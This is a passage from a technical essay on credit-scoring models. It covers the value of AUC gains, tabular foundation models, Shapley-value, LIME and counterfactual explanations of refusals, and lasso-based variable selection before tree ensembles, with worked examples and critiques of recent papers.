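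The 5.8-point gap may overstate how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model. The study compared logistic regression with gradient boosting and a neural network but did not test an EBM, so it cannot show how much of the gap a readable model with curves would have closed. The logistic regression may also have been a weak baseline. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.162, worse than the 0.129 from predicting the 15.2% default rate for every applicant. One possible cause is giving defaults extra weight in training, which distorts the probabilities without necessarily harming the ranking.

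The more accurate model also treated applicants less equally. Alcarva measured a disparate-impact ratio, which divides a disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions by everyone else's, so 1 means equal rates. The ratio was 0.67 for the logistic regression and 0.58 for the neural network. Training a model to hide group membership raised the ratio to 0.84 but lowered the AUC to 0.765. That is still 3.1 points above the logistic regression, so a lender using this method would keep only part of the accuracy gain.

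### What an AUC point is worth

The monetary value of an AUC point depends on how many applications the lender receives, how many it approves and how much a default costs. A worked example based on Alcarva's figures shows roughly how to convert AUC points into money.

Suppose the risk scores of borrowers who repay and borrowers who default follow two bell curves with the same spread, whose centres are $d$ standard deviations apart. The AUC is then

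$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.734 corresponds to a distance of 0.88, and 0.792 to a distance of 1.15. The better model pulls the two groups further apart, so fewer defaulters end up on the safe side of any cut-off.

Now suppose the lender has 20,000 applicants, of whom 15.2%, or 3,040, would default, and it approves the 80% with the lowest scores:

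| | AUC 0.734 | AUC 0.792 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans approved | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Approved borrowers who default | about 1,680 | about 1,430 |
| Default rate among approved loans | 10.5% | 8.9% |

With the better model, the lender avoids about 250 defaults and lends instead to 250 borrowers who repay. If each swap is worth 2,000 euros, the lender gains about 500,000 euros, or 85,000 per AUC point. It could also use the better model to grow, approving about 87% of applicants instead of 80% at the same 10.5% default rate.

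At the same 85,000 euros a point, the 2.4 points gained by moving from a linear model to an EBM in the comparisons at the start of this section would be worth around 200,000 euros. Moving from the EBM to LightGBM would add 0.2 points, worth about 17,000 euros, and the extra validation and work of explaining refusals could easily cost more than that. But a bank with two million applications would gain 1.7 million euros from the same 0.2 points, and its validation costs would not be a hundred times higher. A very large lender can therefore have a sound business reason to prefer an ensemble even when a small lender does not.

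The example assumes that scores follow neat bell curves, which real scores do not. AUC also covers every possible cut-off, while a lender uses only one or a few, so two models with the same AUC can result in different numbers of approved defaulters at a cut-off the lender uses. A bank with its own test data can skip the formula and count the defaulters it would have approved using each model.

### Opaque models that now beat tree ensembles

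LightGBM and its relatives, the opaque standard in the comparisons above, are no longer the standard in general. In TabArena's 2025 results, two ordinary neural networks already had slightly higher ratings than LightGBM, though the differences were within the margin of error. Tabular foundation models were a stronger challenge. One of them, TabPFNv2, had the best result on 11 of the 51 data sets, more than any other entry, although it could handle only 33 of them because it was limited to 10,000 training rows and 500 variables.

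*Beyond IID* (2026) tested three openly available tabular foundation models against eight older kinds of model on 142 data sets. The foundation models led on small tables and on data with random test samples, and they were competitive on many harder tasks with up to 100,000 training rows. Tuned trees and conventional neural networks did better on larger tables and when the test cases came from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country. Some of the researchers work at Prior Labs, which develops tabular foundation models, so their account of where these models fail is especially credible.

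TabArena picks its test rows at random, but a lender trains a model on past borrowers and uses it to score future ones, whose circumstances may have changed. Random test rows can overstate the accuracy of a model that exploits patterns tied to a particular period. Where a task requires it, *Beyond IID* tests only on cases later than the training data. It included logistic regression but no EBM, so it doesn't show whether the EBM's small deficit on credit data would grow or shrink from one year to the next.

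TabArena still updates its leaderboard, which now also covers these harder tests. A June 2026 copy of the original ranking in Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* had the linear model at 962 and random forests at 1,171, about 260 behind boosted trees. The order of these three had not changed since the paper. Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark*, a commercial ranking from October 2026, puts foundation models well above boosted trees on 19 data sets. It also puts XGBoost below logistic regression, the reverse of TabArena's order, so it is more useful for finding new models than for measuring the gap.

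For lenders, the foundation models' lead has so far been small. The better of the two lost to LightGBM on two of the four credit data sets in the table and beat it by at most 0.3 points on the others. It gained 1.2 points on insurance purchases, and these were 2025 models, so their successors may do better. Foundation models would also give a validator more to check. A bank can store a tree ensemble as a fixed set of rules and run it again, but a foundation model takes the labelled training rows as input every time it makes a prediction. To reproduce a refusal a year later, the bank would need the same network and the same past borrowers' records.

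## Explaining a finished ensemble with Shapley values and counterfactuals

A lender that keeps a tree ensemble for its extra accuracy still has to tell refused applicants why. Most lenders use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method analyses the finished model's predictions without changing the model. The best-known method, the Shapley value, divides a prediction among the variables. Others fit a simple model around one applicant, or search for changes that would have got her approved. These methods compute different things, so they can give different reasons for the same refusal even when the software works correctly.

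### Dividing a prediction among the variables

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised his formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. In a credit model the variables are the players, and the amount to divide is the gap between one applicant's prediction and a baseline, usually the average prediction. Let $N$ be the set of all variables, and let $v(S)$ be the average prediction when the variables in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others vary. The Shapley value of variable $j$ is

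$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the change from adding $j$ to the variables in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those variables come before $j$. The formula therefore averages the effect of adding $j$ over every order.

In the earlier example of four equal groups of borrowers, people with both a late payment and a job change default at 25% and everyone else at 5%. An applicant with both factors has a predicted risk of 25%, against a baseline of 10%. With only the late payment fixed, the average prediction is 15%, because half of late payers have also changed jobs. Fixing only the job change also gives 15%.

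| Order | Late payment adds | Job change adds |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment first | 5 points (10% to 15%) | 10 points (15% to 25%) |
| Job change first | 10 points (15% to 25%) | 5 points (10% to 15%) |
| Average | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |

The two values add up to the 15-point gap, but removing either factor alone would cut her risk from 25% to 5%, a drop of 20 points. Both figures are right. The risk is high only when the two factors occur together, so removing either one eliminates the whole excess, while the Shapley values split the 15-point gap between them. An applicant who read 7.5 points as the benefit of a clean payment record would greatly underestimate it.

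A Shapley value can also overstate the effect of changing a feature. For an applicant with a late payment but no job change, the same calculation gives the late payment +2.5 points and the steady job −7.5, yet removing the late payment would leave her risk at exactly 5%.

Neupane, Griva and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Explaining Unlawful Insider Trading*, list four properties that make the Shapley value attractive. The values add up to the whole gap between a prediction and the baseline, variables that contribute equally get equal values, a variable that contributes nothing gets zero, and when two models are added together, each variable's value is the sum of its values in the two models. No other way of dividing the gap has all four properties.

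### How TreeSHAP computes the values

With 312 variables there are about $8 \times 10^{93}$ subsets, too many to apply the formula directly. SHAP, the usual software, includes a method for trees called TreeSHAP. An ensemble's output is a sum over its trees, so TreeSHAP can handle each tree separately and add the results. In a tree of depth four, any path to a leaf tests at most four variables, and TreeSHAP can ignore the rest for that path.

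One version of TreeSHAP compares the applicant with each borrower in a reference sample. At every split, it checks whether the two would take the same branch. If they would, the variable makes no difference there. If they would part, the route depends on whose value the model uses. This gives a short list for each leaf of the variables that must come from the applicant and those that must come from the reference borrower, and a simple formula turns the list into shares. For the applicant with both factors, the comparisons are:

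| Reference borrower | Reference risk | Late payment | Job change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 5% | 10 | 10 |
| Late payment only | 5% | 0 | 20 |
| Job change only | 5% | 20 | 0 |
| Both factors | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 10% | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Another version of the Shapley calculation needs no reference sample. When a variable is left out, the calculation follows both branches of any split on that variable and weights them by the number of training rows that went each way. The work grows with the number of leaves times the square of the depth. An ensemble of 200 trees of depth four has up to 3,200 leaves, so the calculation takes about 3,200 × 16, or 51,000, small steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly.

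TreeSHAP's results are exact and involve no random numbers, and its defenders rightly make much of this.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing only an "approximation of the model", built by a different system. That describes LIME well, but TreeSHAP builds no second model. It computes a defined quantity from the ensemble's leaves, though that quantity may still not be what the applicant wants to know.

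### From values to a refusal notice

To write a notice, the lender computes Shapley values for a refused applicant, combines related variables, ranks those that raised her risk, and prints a description of the top few. Two choices in this process can change the result.

One is the reference group. If the lender compares the applicant above only with approved borrowers who had also paid late, the job change gets all 20 points. If it compares her with approved borrowers who had also changed jobs, the late payment gets all 20. Defenders reply that the lender can fix one reference group in advance and use it for everybody, so that the lender can't pick a convenient comparison for each applicant.

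The best argument for Shapley values as a legal tool is their similarity to the scorecard methods approved under Regulation B. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that in an additive model, a variable's Shapley value is the height of its curve minus the average height. For a scorecard, this is the points shortfall described in the regulation's commentary. A lender can therefore present Shapley values as an extension of an approved method to models with interactions, though these models have no points table to check the values against.

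The other choice is how to group variables. Suppose the risk is 25% for applicants with two kinds of late payment and a job change, and 5% for everyone else. Compared with an applicant who has none of the three, each factor gets a Shapley value of 6.7 of the 20 points. Adding the two late-payment values gives 13.3, so late payment is the main reason. But if the lender combines them into a single variable before calculating Shapley values, late payment and job change get 10 points each. A lender that groups its variables should therefore decide how to calculate each group's value before it sees the results.

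### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", dates from 2016. It creates random variations on the applicant's data, runs the model on each one, gives more weight to the variations closest to her, and fits a small linear model to the predictions. Zhang, Chen and Tian (2025), in *A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, give the formula:

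$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $g$ is a simple model from the set $G$, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ near the applicant, $\pi_x$ defines "near", and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The coefficients of the selected $g$ are the explanation.

Tree ensembles suit LIME poorly because their predictions change in steps. In a very narrow neighbourhood there may be no step at all, and every coefficient is zero. A wide neighbourhood includes people unlike the applicant. The random variations also differ from run to run, so the main reason can change even when nothing else does. A lender can make the software reuse the same random numbers, but the main reason can still depend on which numbers were used.

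A counterfactual explanation describes a similar application that the model would have approved. With a 6% cut-off, the applicant with both factors has two counterfactuals, one without the late payment and one without the job change. The EU's Court of Justice suggested a similar kind of explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Such an explanation may not be useful. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) contrasts telling an applicant that she would have been approved at 50 or younger with telling her to cancel some credit cards. Researchers call the second kind of advice "recourse".

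Even practical counterfactual advice can fail. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000, whose bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She gets a pay rise and plans to save the money over two years. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that being 34 by then won't matter. Neither assumption follows from the explanation, and either may be false in a random forest, where the boundary between approval and refusal can be very irregular.

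Their remedy is an "explanation card" that states how far the advice holds. In an example based on German credit data, the bank refuses an applicant without savings and tells her to save 100 marks. The card adds that saving more is fine, that opening a current account would invalidate the advice, and that other changes, such as a new job, might also invalidate it. The model in this example is a single decision tree, so a range of safe values is easy to find. An ensemble of 200 trees divides applicants into far smaller regions, so its card might guarantee little. A monotone constraint on savings would at least ensure that saving more never hurts an applicant, provided nothing else changes.

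Günther and colleagues also propose that developers use the cards to meet the AI Act's transparency requirements. Under a 2026 amendment, those requirements apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

### When one variable is a copy of another

When variables are correlated, Shapley values depend on how the formula fills in the variables it treats as missing. The *interventional* version draws their values from the whole population, ignoring what the known variables imply about them. The *observational* version draws them only from people who share the known values. Suppose a model uses only $x_1$, $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, and an applicant's prediction is 10 points above the baseline. The interventional version attributes all 10 points to $x_1$, while the observational version attributes 5 points to each variable.

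| Variables fixed | Interventional: points above baseline | Observational: points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 10 | 10 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 10 and 0 | 5 and 5 |

The versions differ only in the third row. Anyone who knows $x_2$ also knows $x_1$, so the observational version credits $x_2$ with the full 10 points whenever $x_2$ comes first.

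The case for 10 and 0 is that the model never uses $x_2$. If a lender named $x_2$ in a notice, it would be giving a reason that played no part in the calculation, contrary to the commentary on Regulation B. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) links this duty of accuracy to the law's purpose of preventing discrimination, because without it a lender could give an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic.

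One argument for 5 and 5 is that the interventional version runs the model on impossible people, whose $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. Günther and colleagues proved in 2025 that when all real cases have $x_1 = x_2$, someone can change a model's predictions for the impossible cases, and with them the Shapley values, without changing the prediction for any real person. The 10-and-0 answer can also hide a proxy. If $x_1$ were a postcode score that tracked ethnicity almost perfectly, ethnicity would get zero, which would be correct for the formula but would do little to help the people refused.

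For a refusal notice, giving $x_1$ 10 points and $x_2$ 0 fits the legal wording better, and TreeSHAP computes this split when it uses a reference sample. The observational version is more useful to an investigator looking for discrimination. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ record the same fact, the lender can avoid the choice by grouping them, because the group gets 10 points under either version.

### Disagreement and instability

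Explanation methods often disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared several and found that LIME and a sampling-based version of SHAP agreed well on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but less well on tabular data and text.

Zhang, Chen and Tian tested LIME and SHAP on 6,471 Chinese bond issuers, 50 of which defaulted the following year. They trained four models on 16 variables, averaged each variable's LIME and SHAP values over the test cases, and measured how similar the two sets of averages were, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation.

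| Model | AUC | Similarity of LIME and SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.637 | 0.35 |
| Decision tree | 0.937 | 0.17 |
| Random forest | 0.992 | 0.14 |
| XGBoost | 0.991 | −0.02 |

They read this as evidence that simpler models are more interpretable, but the numbers don't support a strong conclusion. A variable's positive and negative Shapley values largely cancel out across a population, so their average is mostly noise. In the logistic regression, income growth has an average SHAP value of 23.5, and no other variable's average exceeds 4 in absolute value. If income growth is excluded, the published figures give a similarity of about −0.49. Both methods should recover roughly the same coefficients from a logistic regression, so such low agreement reflects the averaging more than the models.

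SHAP seems steadier than LIME on tree-based models. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports that it was consistently more robust, with a score of 0.902 for a random forest. In the same tests, TreeSHAP sometimes gave every variable a value of zero on an XGBoost model with an AUC above 0.99. The paper treats this as evidence that explanations of an overfitted model carry no information. But Shapley values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, so all zeros can be correct only if the model predicted the average. A near-perfect classifier seldom does that, so a numerical fault seems at least as likely.

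The most relevant test for refusal notices is *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), which compared variable rankings across different models using the Taiwanese credit card data. The strongest and weakest variables kept stable ranks, while those in the middle often moved a lot. A lender can therefore be fairly confident of its model's main drivers, but the third and fourth reasons in a notice may well come from the unstable middle of the ranking. The study ranked variables over a whole data set, so one applicant's reasons could be more or less stable.

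SHAP rankings are less stable under retraining when variables are correlated. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) traces part of this instability to how boosting works. When two variables carry similar information, whichever one the early trees happen to use gains an advantage that later trees reinforce. A slightly different training run can reverse the two variables' SHAP ranks with hardly any change in accuracy.

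Defenders can fairly answer that different models ought to have different explanations. A notice has to describe the model that refused the applicant, and TreeSHAP gives the same result for that model every time. This justifies the notice but doesn't help a credit manager who wants to know what drives defaults, because the ranking partly reflects chance in training.

Seemingly harmless data preparation, such as cutting age into bands or recoding a category, can also change a variable's apparent importance, according to *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025). A firm that wanted to mislead could exploit this, so a supervisor can't take its explanations on trust.

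### What the values cannot tell an applicant

A refused applicant will naturally want to know what would happen if she cleared her debts or stayed longer in a job. Shapley values cannot reliably answer this, as two small models show:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 5% | 1% |
| Late payment only | 5% | 7% |
| Job change only | 5% | 7% |
| Both factors | 25% | 25% |
| Baseline | 10% | 10% |
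| Shapley values for an applicant with both | 7.5 and 7.5 | 7.5 and 7.5 |

With a cut-off of 6%, removing the late payment would get the applicant approved under model A but not under model B. Her prediction, the baseline and the two Shapley values are the same for both models, so she could not tell from the explanation which one the lender uses.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind. It covers any method whose values add up to the gap and which, in an additive model, scores each variable by its own curve alone. SHAP meets both conditions. Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a variable would raise the prediction, and has only the explanation to go on. Let sensitivity be the probability of a right answer when it would, and specificity the probability of a right answer when it would not, each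 for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which a coin toss also achieves. The proof takes two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant, then adjusts them further away until their Shapley values match. This is possible because the values depend on the baseline population, most of whom are nothing like her.

The theorem requires a type of model flexible enough to allow those adjustments, which neural networks usually are. The proof uses sloping lines, while trees predict in steps, so the proof as written does not cover trees. However, models A and B are both trees of depth two and show the same problem. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular and three image data sets, training ten neural networks on each and checking 20 test cases per network. SHAP was close to guessing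 in almost every experiment. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not reliably. These results do not measure error rates for boosted trees on loan data.

They propose changing the input and running the model again. For smoothly varying models with ten variables, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect most effects of a given size. Trees make this easier. An ensemble of 200 trees of depth four has at most 3,000 thresholds, so 3,000 predictions are enough to try every change in a single variable that could affect an applicant. A lender can run these predictions for each refused applicant and report the results, so that she doesn't have to infer them from a ranking.

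Günther and colleagues (2025) asked more broadly how much one explanation reveals about the rest of the model. They start with every model of a given type that gives the applicant her actual prediction, then keep only those that would also give her the same explanation. If the remaining models can fit random outcomes as well as the original set, the explanation is uninformative. By this standard, Shapley values are informative for single trees of limited depth but not for those of unlimited depth. The limited-depth result is encouraging for lenders, who use shallow trees, but it applies to one tree rather than a sum of hundreds.

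They conclude that such explanations, in their current form, are hard to reconcile with the AI Act's right to an explanation. The mathematics doesn't establish that much. Additive models with sufficiently detailed curves also fail the test, even though their Shapley values are exact and depend only on the variable concerned. The test measures whether an applicant's explanation reveals how the model would treat other people. An outside auditor who has only refusal letters needs to know that, but the applicant may be satisfied with an accurate account of her own score.

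The case for Shapley values is stronger when validators use them to look for faults in a model. A validator might plot the Shapley values for age across many borrowers and see a strange jump at 40. She has the model, so she can test her suspicion, and a misleading plot wastes only an afternoon. She still has to read the plot carefully. In a heart-disease example from Günther and colleagues' 2026 paper, the Shapley values for age rise with age, yet making one patient older lowers his predicted risk. Changing his age also changes the Shapley values of his other variables, which the plot for age doesn't show. The paper's card adds a band showing how much predictions move when only age changes, and a wide band is a warning not to rely on the plot.

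### Tests with lenders and with people

The largest evaluation on lending models comes from FinRegLab, an American research organisation, working with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford. FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), an update of work from 2022, covers tools from seven technology companies and several open-source tools, including SHAP. The researchers applied them to a range of underwriting models and judged their fidelity, consistency and usability for the disclosures that lenders owe refused applicants. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* concludes that the tools "hold promise" and calls for regulatory guidance to make their use more consistent. This is cautious support, and the tools may have changed in the several years since. The CFPB has meanwhile done the opposite of what the report recommended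 by withdrawing the guidance it had.

There is less evidence that explanations improve people's decisions. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Belém and colleagues had fraud analysts review real transactions. The analysts were slowest but most accurate with the transaction data alone. Showing them the model's score as well made them less accurate, and adding an explanation from LIME, SHAP or a third method recovered only part of the loss. The result may not apply to loan officers, let alone refused applicants, but it is a reason not to assume that an explanation helps just because it is correct.

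Researchers have been slow to fill such gaps. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers and found that 77% proposed a new method.

### Whether an explanation can show that a refusal was wrong

European law gives people explanations partly so that they can contest decisions, but in several papers from 2026 researchers doubt that the usual methods serve this purpose. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which firms comply formally while consumers learn nothing they can use. He wants the right to an explanation to include a legal justification, which gives reasons why the decision was acceptable, as well as an account of how the model produced it. A list of Shapley values doesn't provide that justification. But a bank can write a persuasive justification for almost any refusal,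 so it would still need to be backed by a faithful account of the model.

A faithful explanation does not make the decision right. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) points out that an explanation is still faithful when it correctly shows a model's bias. Such an explanation may be the most useful one an applicant could get, but only if she recognises the bias.

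*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines what an applicant can infer when an explanation conflicts with common sense. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances. Even if common sense is right that it shouldn't, this proves only that the model is wrong about some applicant similar to her. The model may overrate people who ask for more and still be right about her. The paper also proves similar limits for counterfactuals and for anchors, which are rules that nearly always lead to the same decision for applicants similar to her. Common sense can also mislead, since a bank may have a good reason to approve an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old.

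*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) is more favourable to counterfactuals in one respect, since they seem to avoid some of the usual objections to a right to explanation, such as that laypeople lack the statistical knowledge to interpret one. But the limit that Freiesleben and colleagues describe still applies, because an applicant can understand exactly what would have got her approved and still have no evidence that the refusal was a mistake.

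They identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The first is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose a lender could just as reasonably have chosen any of 100 models, and 30 of them would approve an applicant it refused. If she deserves approval, 70 models are wrong about her, and if she doesn't, 30 are. A model picked at random therefore had at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. This is a strong argument against treating her score as a fact, but it doesn't show that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. If she really is too risky, all 70 refusals are correct. The lender would also have to train and keep the other models, which few will do voluntarily.

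Another kind is evidence that the model never saw, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The last is a mistake in the data, such as a late payment that belongs to somebody with the same name. To find and correct it, an applicant needs to see the values the lender used and have the lender rerun the model with the correct one, neither of which requires a theory of explanation. Rerunning the model is as easy for an ensemble as for a scorecard.

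## Selecting variables with the lasso before fitting a tree ensemble

An ensemble that uses 8 variables is easier to explain than one that uses 300, because a refusal has at most 8 possible reasons and a validator has only 8 inputs to check. The lasso, a penalised linear model, can reduce the number of variables because its penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. In a lasso-then-trees pipeline, the lasso selects the variables and a tree ensemble then uses them to make the predictions.

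Galvão and Moral tested such pipelines in two 2025 papers. *Asymptotic Consistency and Generalization in Hybrid Models of Regularized Selection* used artificial data, where the researchers knew which variables mattered. *Non-Heuristic Selection via Hybrid Regularized and Machine Learning Models for Insurance* applied them to predicting who would buy travel insurance. Galvão and Moral recommend the approach to firms that need both accuracy and transparency, but their ensembles mostly predicted better without the linear step.

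### The pipeline step by step

In the simulation study, the pipeline has four steps:

1. Fit a lasso, ridge or elastic net model to all the variables. (The elastic net mixes the lasso's penalty with ridge's.) Set the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which means fitting the model repeatedly on most of the rows and measuring its error on the rest.
2. Rank the variables by the absolute size of their coefficients.
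3. Fit ordinary linear regressions to the top variable, the top two and so on up to ten, and keep the number with the lowest cross-validated error.
4. Fit a random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost or H2O GBM (another boosted ensemble) to the variables that remain.

Galvão and Moral combined each of the three selectors with each of the five ensembles, and compared the 15 hybrids with the three linear models and the five ensembles on their own. They also mention a simpler rule, keeping every variable with a non-zero coefficient. Ridge gives every variable a non-zero coefficient, so it would have kept them all under that rule, but in the results it kept a short list.

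The ensembles used "alone" also select variables. Each trains on all the variables, ranks them by its own importance score, and keeps up to ten in the same way. The study therefore compares a linear selector with a tree-based one, and provides little evidence about whether to select variables at all.

### When the lasso finds the right variables

Galvão and Moral propose that, given enough data, the pipeline will find exactly the right variables and predict as well as any model could. They assume that the outcome depends on only a few of the variables, that the linear selector finds exactly those variables with a probability approaching 1 as the number of rows grows, and that an ensemble fitted to the right variables approaches the lowest achievable error. The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions, and half of it repeats the one about the selector. They acknowledge that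 this is a principle rather than a formal theorem, so "conjecture" is a fair name.

The conjecture then depends on the selector finding the right variables, and for this it relies on two conditions from the theory of the lasso. One is the irrepresentable condition of Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*. To check it, all the variables are put on a common scale, and each variable that does not affect the outcome is predicted by linear regression from the ones that do. Each coefficient is multiplied by +1 if the relevant variable it belongs to raises the outcome and by −1 if that variable lowers it. The sum of the results must lie between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant variable.

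Suppose late payments and heavy credit use both raise the risk of default and are uncorrelated with each other. The table also contains an old internal risk grade that adds no information but equals 0.6 times late payments plus 0.6 times credit use plus some noise. The weights sum to 1.2, so the condition fails. A coefficient of 1 on the grade can replace coefficients of 0.6 on each of the other two variables, which reduces the lasso penalty from 1.2 to 1. With weights of 0.4, it would replace coefficients totaling only 0.8, so using the grade would increase the penalty.

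Zhao and Yu proved that the irrepresentable condition is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to recover the true model. If it fails, neither more data nor a different penalty helps. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) points out that the condition becomes restrictive when there are many variables, which explains why the lasso often selects many irrelevant ones.

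The irrepresentable condition guards only against keeping the wrong variables. According to *Constraints and Conditions* (2016), the smallest true nonzero coefficient must also be large enough to detect, or the lasso may drop variables that belong in the model. Galvão and Moral call this "signal strength".

*Least angle and $\ell_1$ penalized regression* (2008) concludes that the lasso usually keeps the true variables along with some noise variables, and suggests using it as a filter before a second step. A tree ensemble could serve as that second step because it can mostly ignore a few useless columns, but it cannot use a column that the filter has removed.

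The theory has a more basic limitation, because Zhao and Yu assume that a linear formula generated the data. A lender has no need for an ensemble with such data, and if the true formula isn't linear, their theorem gives no assurance that the lasso will find the right variables.

### A test on artificial data

For the simulations, Galvão and Moral used a well-known test function from Friedman:

$$y = 10x_4 + 5x_5 + 20(x_3-0.5)^2 + 10\sin(\pi x_1 x_2) + \varepsilon$$

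Each variable is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the others. The noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 1, so no model can have an expected RMSE below 1. Only the first five variables affect the outcome. The researchers added irrelevant variables to bring the total to as many as 100, tried samples of up to 1,000 rows, and generated ten data sets for each combination.

They judged each selection in two ways. Recovery is the share of the five real variables that a method keeps. The Jaccard index also penalises surplus variables:

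$$J = \frac{|S\cap\hat S|}{|S\cup\hat S|}$$

Here $S$ is the set of real variables and $\hat S$ is the set the method keeps. If there are five real variables and the method keeps eight variables, four of them real, its recovery is 4/5, or 0.80. Its Jaccard index is 4/9, or 0.44, because the two sets share four variables and contain nine distinct variables in total.

These are the appendix results for 100 variables and 1,000 rows:

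| Model | RMSE | Jaccard index | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost alone | 1.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CatBoost after lasso | 1.88 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| CatBoost after ridge | 1.95 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| CatBoost after elastic net | 1.97 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| LightGBM alone | 1.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| LightGBM after lasso | 1.94 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Random forest alone | 1.90 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Random forest after lasso | 2.25 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
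| Lasso alone | 2.60 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

CatBoost without the lasso kept exactly the right five variables in all ten runs. The lasso kept about eight, including roughly four that were noise, and usually missed a real one. Adding the lasso also made the predictions worse. In all 180 comparisons that can be made from the appendix between a hybrid and the same ensemble alone, with at least 10 variables and 100 rows, the ensemble alone has the lower average error.

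The third step of the pipeline probably causes part of the surplus. A noise variable ranks highly only if it happens to match the outcome in the available rows. Cross-validation then tests the variable on those same rows, so the chance match still looks useful. Re-ranking the variables within each round of cross-validation would make the test fairer.

The paper's main tables show better results for the hybrids than its appendix does for the same settings. With 50 variables and 1,000 rows, CatBoost's RMSE rises from 1.51 alone to 1.59 after the elastic net in the main tables, but from 1.35 to 2.10 in the appendix.

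The appendix's figures are more plausible than the main table's. A linear model misses all the variation due to $x_3$ and about a third of the variation due to $x_1$ and $x_2$. Including the noise, this leaves an error variance of about 6.9, so the best possible linear model has an RMSE of about 2.62. The lasso's RMSE is 2.64 in the appendix but 2.25 in the main table, which is lower than any linear model could be expected to reach. CatBoost's errors in the appendix with 5, 10, 50 and 100 variables are 2.01, 1.34, 1.35 and 1.36. Their average is 1.515, which nearly matches the main table's 1.51, so the main table's column for 50 variables seems to be an average over all four settings.

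### Why a linear selector misses x3

More rows did not help the lasso find the remaining variable. With 50 candidates, its recovery was 0.80 at both 100 and 1,000 rows, while CatBoost's rose from 0.88 to 1.00. Recovery counts the variables found without identifying them, but judging by the formula, the lasso most likely missed $x_3$.

The term $20(x_3-0.5)^2$ adds 5 to the outcome when $x_3$ is 0 or 1 and nothing when it is 0.5. The best-fitting straight line through this U shape is flat. The covariance between $x_3$ and this term is proportional to the average of $(x_3-0.5)^3$, which is zero because the positive and negative values cancel. The variables are independent, so $x_3$ has no indirect linear relationship with the outcome through another variable either.

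The irrepresentable condition holds here because, with independent variables, its total is zero for every irrelevant variable. The signal-strength requirement fails because the best linear coefficient for $x_3$ is exactly zero. More data only brings the estimate closer to zero, so the conjecture does not apply to the function that Galvão and Moral chose to illustrate it.

An ensemble that never receives $x_3$ has to treat its effect as noise. The variance of that effect is

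$$\mathrm{Var}\big(20(x_3-0.5)^2\big) = 400\left(\frac{1}{80}-\frac{1}{144}\right) = 2.22$$

where 1/80 is the average of $(x_3-0.5)^4$ and 1/144 is the square of the average of $(x_3-0.5)^2$. Adding the noise variance of 1 gives 3.22, so the expected RMSE cannot fall below about 1.795, however good the ensemble is. The same calculation for the other variables gives:

| Missing variable | Added squared error | Lowest possible RMSE |
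|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ or $x_2$ | about 6.5 | 2.74 |
| $x_3$ | 2.22 | 1.80 |
| $x_4$ | 8.33 | 3.06 |
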